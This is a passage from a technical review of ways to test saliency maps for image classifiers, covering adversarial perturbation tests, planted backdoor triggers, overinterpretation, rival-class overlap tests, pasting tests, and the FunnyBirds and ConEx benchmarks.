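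3. Restore the original pixels in the map's order of importance, recording the class probability along the way.
4. Compute the area under the curve. As with insertion, higher is better.

The second step is a standard attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the attack does not change the label, the tester skips the picture.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 16 kinds of map on 15 combinations of five convolutional networks and three datasets (ImageNet, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays). Two of the maps, an edge detector and random values, were baselines that should do badly. The researchers counted how often each test ranked the edge detector second to last and the random map last.

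| Test | Edge detector second to last | Random map last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Insertion on black | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Insertion on a blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Small perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The new test clearly succeeds here. Averaged over all the combinations, deletion even scored the random map (0.302) slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.310; lower is better).

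The researchers also checked whether each test ranked the methods similarly across the 15 combinations, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ was 0.466 for small perturbations, 0.432 for insertion on a blur, 0.353 for insertion on black and 0.236 for deletion. The lead over insertion on a blur is small, and the two baselines inflate the 0.466. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and a τ of 0.466 means that about 88 of them are in the same order. But 29 of the pairs include a baseline, and these always agree because the baselines always rank last. Among the 14 real methods, only about 59 of 91 pairs agree, which gives a τ of roughly 0.30. Agreement also does not show that a ranking is right, because a test with a constant bias would also produce consistent results.

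Nieradzik and colleagues also cite the smoothness of their curves as evidence. The probability held steady or rose in 96.7 per cent of steps, while the curves from the older tests moved in the expected direction in only 65 to 67 per cent. But the attack shifts every pixel in the direction that should lower the probability, so undoing any of those shifts should raise it, whatever order the map gives. The smoothness is therefore little evidence about the quality of the maps. It suggests that the network responds almost linearly to such tiny changes.

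### An advantage for gradient maps

That near-linearity creates a problem because, to a first approximation, maps score well for resembling the gradient that the tester used for the attack. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel i, changing the pixel by 1/255 in the harmful direction raises the loss by about |gᵢ|/255, and restoring it removes the same amount. Restoring pixels in descending order of |gᵢ| therefore gives the quickest recovery. With the usual loss, −log p, a plain gradient map of the class probability p ranks the pixels in the same order.

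The results fit this account. SmoothGrad scored 0.562 and plain gradients 0.544, and averaged over the networks, these two methods ranked highest on all three datasets. The next best method, Grad-CAM++, scored 0.496. But on blurred insertion, plain gradients came last of the 14 real methods. The account is incomplete because it predicts that plain gradients should beat SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad may do better because averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image better predicts the effect of a small but finite change.

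Nieradzik and colleagues repeated all their experiments with PGD instead of FGSM. On the chest X-rays, the share of successful attacks rose from 95.8 to 100 per cent, and the ranking of methods did not change. This shows that the result does not depend on the weakness of a single gradient step. But PGD also follows gradients, so the test does not address the bias. An attack that only observes the network's outputs would be a better check. The researchers did not test one, and they argue against such attacks on the grounds that they could move the picture further from natural images.

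The same bias is more obvious in a related test, *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), which adds a scaled copy of the map to the picture, repeats this several times and measures how far accuracy falls. Adding a gradient map is close to a gradient attack, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad were the only methods of the six tested that consistently beat random noise. Grad-CAM came last on CIFAR-10 for all three networks, although it had come first for all three on insertion. Its maps contain no negative values, so adding one can only brighten the picture, even where darkening would reduce accuracy more.

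Nielsen and colleagues also object to attacking only the highlighted pixels, because an attack designed for the whole picture may not work when only part of it is applied. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a new attack for each region. But the objection applies to the method of Nieradzik and colleagues, in which every picture between the first and the last contains only part of the original attack.

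### Sensitivity without reliance

Both tests measure how sensitive the model is to small changes in a region, which can differ from how much it relied on the region's content. Suppose a toy classifier's husky score is min(1, 2m), where m is the amount of muzzle evidence, and m is 1 in the test picture. Reducing m to 0.99 leaves the score at 1, but hiding the muzzle reduces both m and the score to 0. The score depends entirely on the muzzle, yet a test that makes only tiny changes would find no effect there and would count against a map that correctly highlights the muzzle.

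The opposite error is also possible. A region may be easy to attack because it contains patterns that have little to do with what the picture shows. The attack that turned a photograph of a cat and a dog into an "airliner" left both animals in full view, so it exploited such patterns. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that SHAP, which beat their method, Greedy-AS, on deletion on ImageNet, produces noisy maps that mark vulnerable but meaningless pixels. They accept that Greedy-AS also selects the regions most open to attack, but argue that these regions may still be meaningful because they cover the object. This argument relies on the regions looking plausible, which a test of faithfulness should not require.

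The size of a change is also a poor indicator of whether the picture still resembles those the network was trained on. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that their perturbation alters the distribution of brightness values no more than brightening the whole picture by one level would. They also note that many changes of this size, such as subtracting one level from every pixel, do not affect the class probability. The attack has a large effect because of its pattern, which the distribution of brightness values does not capture.

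The scores also depend on how easy the model is to fool. Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with copies trained for only one or two passes through the data. Fooling the well-trained networks took a much smaller perturbation within the highlighted region. They conclude that the score reflects the model's weaknesses as well as the explanation's. As with deletion and insertion curves, comparing maps of one model, alongside matched controls, is therefore safer than comparing raw scores from different models.

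### Planting the cause of an error

Testers can also use an attack as a known cause of a label change. If they alter only one region and the label changes, a good map for the new label should highlight that region.

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, did this with crops from 112 of their own photographs, so that none could have been in the network's training set. Software divided each picture into segments by colour. The researchers then attacked up to ten of the largest segments, one at a time, until the network labelled the picture "wolf spider". They discarded failed attempts and kept 608 altered pictures.

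Göpfert and colleagues compared LIME, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients, choosing regions of equal size from each map. Their main measure was the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the highlighted and attacked regions divided by the total area the two cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. The average rank, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), was 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for Guided Backpropagation and 2.58 for plain gradients. These ranks do not show how often a map found the attacked region, but the researchers report that all three methods found a substantial part of it and did clearly better than random.

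Here a gradient-based attack did not favour gradient maps, and the method that came second in Nieradzik and colleagues' comparison came last. However, the design may favour LIME because LIME highlights whole segments and the attacked regions were also segments, although from a different algorithm. Also, the attack changed the label from "flower" to "wolf spider", but the rest of the picture can still contribute to the "wolf spider" score, so a map that highlights some of it may be correct.

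A tester can make the cause stronger by planting it in the network during training. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses models trained to give a wrong label whenever a small pattern, called a trigger, appears, and checks whether maps highlight the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test with 16 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. One trigger, a smiley face, made ResNet-50 label 95.8 per cent of pictures containing it "bullfrog". During training, the researchers placed the triggers at random positions and blurred their edges so that the network would not simply learn to detect a sharp outline.

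Casper and colleagues correlated each map with the trigger's true position across 100 pictures with triggers. Only patch-by-patch occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. This is a poor result, because a trigger is usually a stronger cue than ordinary evidence. The measure may explain part of the shortfall, since it scores a map against the whole patch even if the network uses only the smile. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion works poorly for very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

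Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, avoid the need for a perfect outline by checking the network's output. In a picture that contains a trigger, they replace the highest-ranked pixels with the matching pixels from the same picture without the trigger. If the map is good, this should remove the trigger quickly, so the false label's logit should fall and the true label's should recover.

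They require both effects because replacing the top pixels of a map made from an adversarial attack might lower the false label's logit without restoring the true label's. Suppose the false label's logit is 10 with the trigger and 2 without it, and the true label's is 3 with the trigger and 9 without it. If replacing the top pixels brings the two logits to 4 and 7.5, it has produced 75 per cent of each change. If it brings them to 2 and 3, the false label's logit has fallen by the full amount but the true label's has not risen, so the combined score is lower.

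Yang and colleagues accept that partly restored pictures may still differ slightly from the images the network was trained on. Like the other tests that plant a known cause, theirs also checks maps only on a strong, local and artificial cue. A method that misses such a cue is hard to trust on an ordinary photograph, but one that finds it may still fail when the evidence is weaker or spread across the whole animal.

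## Does the highlighted region show what is typical of the class?

Even if removing the muzzle from one photograph of a husky changes the label, and the change is not an artefact of the removal, the model may not rely on muzzles in most other photographs of huskies. Evidence that is typical of the class has to recur across photographs of that class.

A region can also affect the label while showing little that is specific to huskies. If most huskies in the training set stood on snow, the model may rely on the snow to recognize them. Or it may rely on thick fur, which raises the scores of twenty breeds at once, so that removing the fur changes the label to some kind of cat.

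Whether snow and fur count as typical depends on what "typical" means. Snow fits the working definition if the model uses it for most huskies, because the definition concerns the model and its training images. Thick fur fits too, although it can't explain why the model chose "husky" over "malamute". Someone who calls a region typical may mean that the model uses it throughout the class, that it belongs to the object itself, or that it distinguishes the class from similar classes, and each of these claims needs a different test.

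### Overinterpretation

The best-known warning comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They use "overinterpretation" for cases in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture where people see nothing relevant. Their search started from the full picture and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the model's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, they kept the last 5 per cent, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels, and replaced the rest with the mean colour. These are the results for ResNet-18:

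| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.17% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 94.76% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.08% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27% |

The original network was almost as accurate on the selected pixels as on full pictures, and slightly more confident. Four people who tried to classify such fragments averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

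On ImageNet, Inception v3, a convolutional network, could reach 90 per cent confidence from an average of 9.14 per cent of the picture. For a pizza, the selected pixels lay mostly on the outline of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, because new networks could learn from them. The 94.96 per cent is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The search used the original network's prediction to choose the pixels, even in the test pictures, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal the label. Rong and colleagues later found that masks alone can reveal the label on CIFAR-10.

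The fragments also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet-18 classified its own fragments with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but another ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8 per cent accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that a network can learn many different patterns from the same pictures. The search may instead have found combinations peculiar to one network, as an adversarial attack does, since there are more than 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024. In either case, pixels that are sufficient for one network need not show anything that other networks use to recognise the class.

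More recent networks can also classify a picture from a small part of it. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for the smallest set of pixels that kept the original label in 15 ImageNet models. These sets averaged 5 to 8 per cent of the picture for large models of the ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA families, and 23 to 25 per cent for the older Inception family. Their location sometimes differed between models. For one picture of a seashell, most of the regions clustered on the upper part of the shell, but ResNet152's was elsewhere.

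These results conflict with the earlier ones in two respects. Kelly and colleagues say that the regions their search tool finds almost always lie inside the object or overlap it, though a region that overlaps the object may be mostly background. They also found larger regions for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones (12.2 per cent against 7.5 for one ConvNeXt-V2 model), whereas Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10.

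The search method probably explains part of the conflict. Kelly and colleagues start with large blocks and refine them, while Carter and colleagues rank single pixels. For Inception v3, the block search needed 24 per cent of the picture just to keep the label, but the pixel search needed only 9 per cent for high confidence. The two studies used different pictures, and Carter and colleagues used only confidently classified ones, but a gap this large suggests that the size and location of a "minimal" region depend heavily on the search method.

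### Passing both deletion and insertion

A region that does well on both curves is roughly necessary and sufficient for the label in one picture. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* defines a stricter standard, in which the region must also reproduce the original class score. A region that meets this standard still explains only one model's output for one picture.

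In the pizza example, Carter and colleagues tested only whether the plate was sufficient for the label. The plate might fail a deletion test if the topping were also sufficient. Even if it passed both tests, a tester would need photographs of pizza in cardboard boxes to learn whether the model generally recognises pizzas by their plates, and neither curve is based on any.

The average of the curves over a thousand pictures measures how reliably the method finds what matters in each picture. That may be something different every time, so the average doesn't show what is typical of the class. If the model relies on the muzzle in a third of its husky photographs, on snow in another third and on a collar in the rest, a method that finds the right region each time gets an excellent average score, even though no single feature matters in more than a third of the photographs.

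### Maps for rival classes

If a region distinguishes huskies from other breeds, the map for "malamute" on the same photograph should differ from the map for "husky". *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) turns this into a test of class sensitivity.

1. Make one map for the model's most probable class and one for its second choice.
2. Keep the top 5 per cent of pixels in each.
3. Compute the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common.
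4. Repeat over many pictures and test statistically whether the median overlap is below 50 per cent.

The threshold is lenient, because two random maps would share only about 5 per cent. Grad-CAM still failed on three of four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt) and passed only on DenseNet-201. It failed on DenseNet-201 as well when Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the network's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolution, as did three of the other five methods.

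Grad-CAM can clearly separate a cat from a dog beside it, but the class-sensitivity test is harder because both classes are usually possible labels for the same object. Their maps can therefore overlap without being wrong. If the model uses the muzzle to identify both "husky" and "malamute", faithful maps for both classes should highlight it. Williamson and colleagues describe many maps as nearly identical, but their statistical test can't establish this, because a failure means only that the data did not show a median overlap below half.

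Their own method, CASE, passed on all four networks, which is what its design should achieve. It takes the gradient γ for the class and the average gradient c for the three classes that the model most often confuses with it, and removes the part that they share:

γ′ = γ − (γ · c / ‖c‖²) c

For example, suppose the husky score has gradient 2 for fur and 3 for pale eyes, and the rivals' average has 2 for fur and 1 for pale eyes. Then γ · c = 7 and ‖c‖² = 5, so γ′ is −0.8 for fur and 1.6 for pale eyes. CASE sets negative totals to zero, so places with only fur disappear from the map. The map is useful for learning why the model preferred "husky", but it leaves out some of the support for that label, because fur also raised the husky score.

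A less class-sensitive map can therefore score better on a concealment test. On VGG-19, hiding the 5 per cent of pixels ranked highest by LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, lowered confidence by 0.154 on average, compared with 0.132 for CASE, although LayerCAM had failed the class-sensitivity test on that network. Williamson and colleagues suggest that background, or evidence shared by several classes, can affect confidence more than the features that distinguish those classes.

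Two random maps would easily pass the overlap test, so it is useful only alongside a test of faithfulness. It also compares classes within one picture, so it can't show whether the distinctive feature appears in other pictures of huskies.

### Averaging the maps over all classes

Another check is to discard the class information and see how much worse the map becomes. Poolpol and colleagues did this in their breast MRI study by averaging each method's maps across "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". With attention masking, random order scored 0.512 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.505 on insertion (higher is better).

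| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| GMAR (first version) | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Grad-CAM's lead over random order on deletion shrinks by about four-fifths, from 0.176 to 0.037. GMAR's lead does not shrink, and Grad-SAM's grows slightly. Those two methods supposedly explain one class, but their maps seem to mark tissue that matters whichever class the tester asks about. A deletion score alone would not reveal this, since both methods beat random order.

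The loss for Grad-CAM may not come from the averaging alone. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients instead of setting negative values to zero, as the ordinary versions do, so they mix evidence for a class with evidence against it. Poolpol and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. They also studied only three classes and one weak model, so the effect could be larger or smaller with other classes or models.

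Unlike the overlap test, this comparison checks whether the class-specific part of a map predicts the model's behaviour. It doesn't identify that part, so a method could gain just as much by correctly highlighting a different scanner mark in each malignant scan.

### Pasting the region onto other pictures

The tests so far leave the region in its original picture. To find out whether the region gets the same label on other backgrounds, Chanchal and colleagues cut regions out and pasted each one onto 100 plain colours and 100 pictures of other classes. ρ is the share of backgrounds on which the model gives the original label. If the model labels a husky's muzzle "husky" on 37 of 100 backgrounds, ρ is 0.37. They did this for 150 pictures from each of four datasets and for three convolutional networks.

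On plain colours, regions found with ConvAD, the paper's method of switching off hidden parts of a network, usually kept the label more often than regions found with fixed fill values. The paper reports an improvement of up to 62.5 per cent. On real pictures, ρ was much lower. Even ConvAD regions that preserved at least 90 per cent of the original confidence kept the label on only about 20 per cent of backgrounds.

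Chanchal and colleagues explain the gap convincingly. A plain colour contains almost no evidence for any class, so a little evidence in the pasted region is enough to decide the prediction. A street scene may already give "traffic light" a high score, which the score for the pasted muzzle's class has to exceed. A low ρ on real pictures may therefore reflect strong evidence for other classes in the background as well as weak evidence in the region.

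The comparison between methods is less convincing because ConvAD's regions were usually larger. In the most extreme case, RegNetY on the Caltech-256 dataset, they covered 26.2 per cent of the picture on average, compared with 6.6 per cent for regions found with an average-colour fill. A fair comparison would paste regions of equal size, along with a matched control from the same photograph.

Pasting the highlighted region into other images tests whether it affects the classifier only in its original surroundings. But the resulting pictures have cut edges and implausible scenes, so pasting introduces artefacts, as masking does. Pasting one husky's muzzle into a hundred images also doesn't show whether other huskies' muzzles would have the same effect.

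The smiley-face trigger for "bullfrog" from Casper and colleagues' experiment would do extremely well in a pasting test, but it isn't typical of the class. Ordinary photographs of bullfrogs don't contain smiley faces, so the network must recognise those frogs by something else.

### Birds with known parts

In real photographs, a tester can rarely remove a beak cleanly or know in advance which parts define a species. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a dataset in which both are possible. It has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can redraw any bird without a given part, so removing the part leaves no patch. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training pictures, so the networks were trained on incomplete birds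 as well as complete ones.

Their test of target sensitivity is a stricter form of the comparison between rival classes. Suppose the bird in the picture shares its beak and tail with species A, and its wings and feet with species B. The map for A should give more importance to the beak and tail than the map for B does, and less to the wings and feet. The test uses only pictures in which removing the parts shared with A lowers the score for A more than removing the parts shared with B does, and vice versa. A random map would score about 0.5.

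Alongside this, the table reports two simpler checks: how often the label stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain, and how often it changes when those parts are hidden. ProtoPNet is a network that classifies a picture by comparing its patches with examples from the training set.

| Explanation and network | Label stays | Label changes | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
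| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, vision transformer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| The same with absolute values | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

ProtoPNet's explanations pass both simple checks more than nine times in ten but do no better than chance at linking parts to species. One reason is that they highlight too much. A map that marks all five parts passes both checks automatically, and ProtoPNet's explanations marked, on average, 42 per cent of the parts and background objects that did not matter. They also tended to give more importance to parts that had less real effect, with an average rank correlation of −0.52.

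Taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients improves the results on both simple checks but makes the maps less sensitive to the class. This supports the suspicion that absolute gradients caused some of Grad-CAM's loss in the MRI study, though the methods and models differ.

The rival birds depend on different parts by design, and Grad-CAM mostly distinguishes them, scoring 0.93 on VGG16. Some of the overlap on photographs that made it fail the test on VGG-19 may therefore be faithful, because the model's top two classes may share evidence.

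FunnyBirds comes close to testing whether a map finds what distinguishes a class. As with Domeniconi and colleagues' synthetic shapes, the background holds no information about the label. But nobody knows exactly what the network uses. The dataset's 50 species cover only a small share of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, and the network may ignore the others. The scores are also averaged over birds and don't measure whether the network relied on the same part each time. Hesse and colleagues accept that the dataset doesn't fully represent natural images, where a beak varies from bird to bird and may be hidden.

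### Recurrence across real photographs

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, go furthest towards measuring recurrence in real photographs. Their method lists visual attributes of a class in words, such as "floppy ears", and uses a segmentation model to look for each one in the class's pictures. It keeps attributes that appear often enough and that cover the object well. It then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each attribute and calculates how much importance falls on it in each picture. For N pictures of a class,

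class-level importance of an attribute = (1/N) × Σ (its total importance in each picture)

One of the paper's examples is "blue eyes" for the Siberian husky. A single concealment can't support this kind of statement, because the statement depends on the whole class.

How ConEx selects attributes limits what it can find. It requires them to cover the object, so it is less likely to select snow, bamboo or the metal token in an X-ray, even if the model relies on them in every picture. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. If the model depends on such a correlation, reducing its influence would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. ConEx is better suited to finding which parts of the object the model uses than to testing whether it uses the object at all.

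An attribute's average importance also doesn't show how many pictures it mattered in. Across 100 husky pictures, blue eyes would have an average importance of 1 if their importance was 1 in every picture, or if it was 10 in ten pictures and 0 in the other ninety. Reporting the share of pictures in which the attribute mattered would separate these cases, and computing the same share for malamutes would show whether blue eyes distinguish huskies from malamutes.
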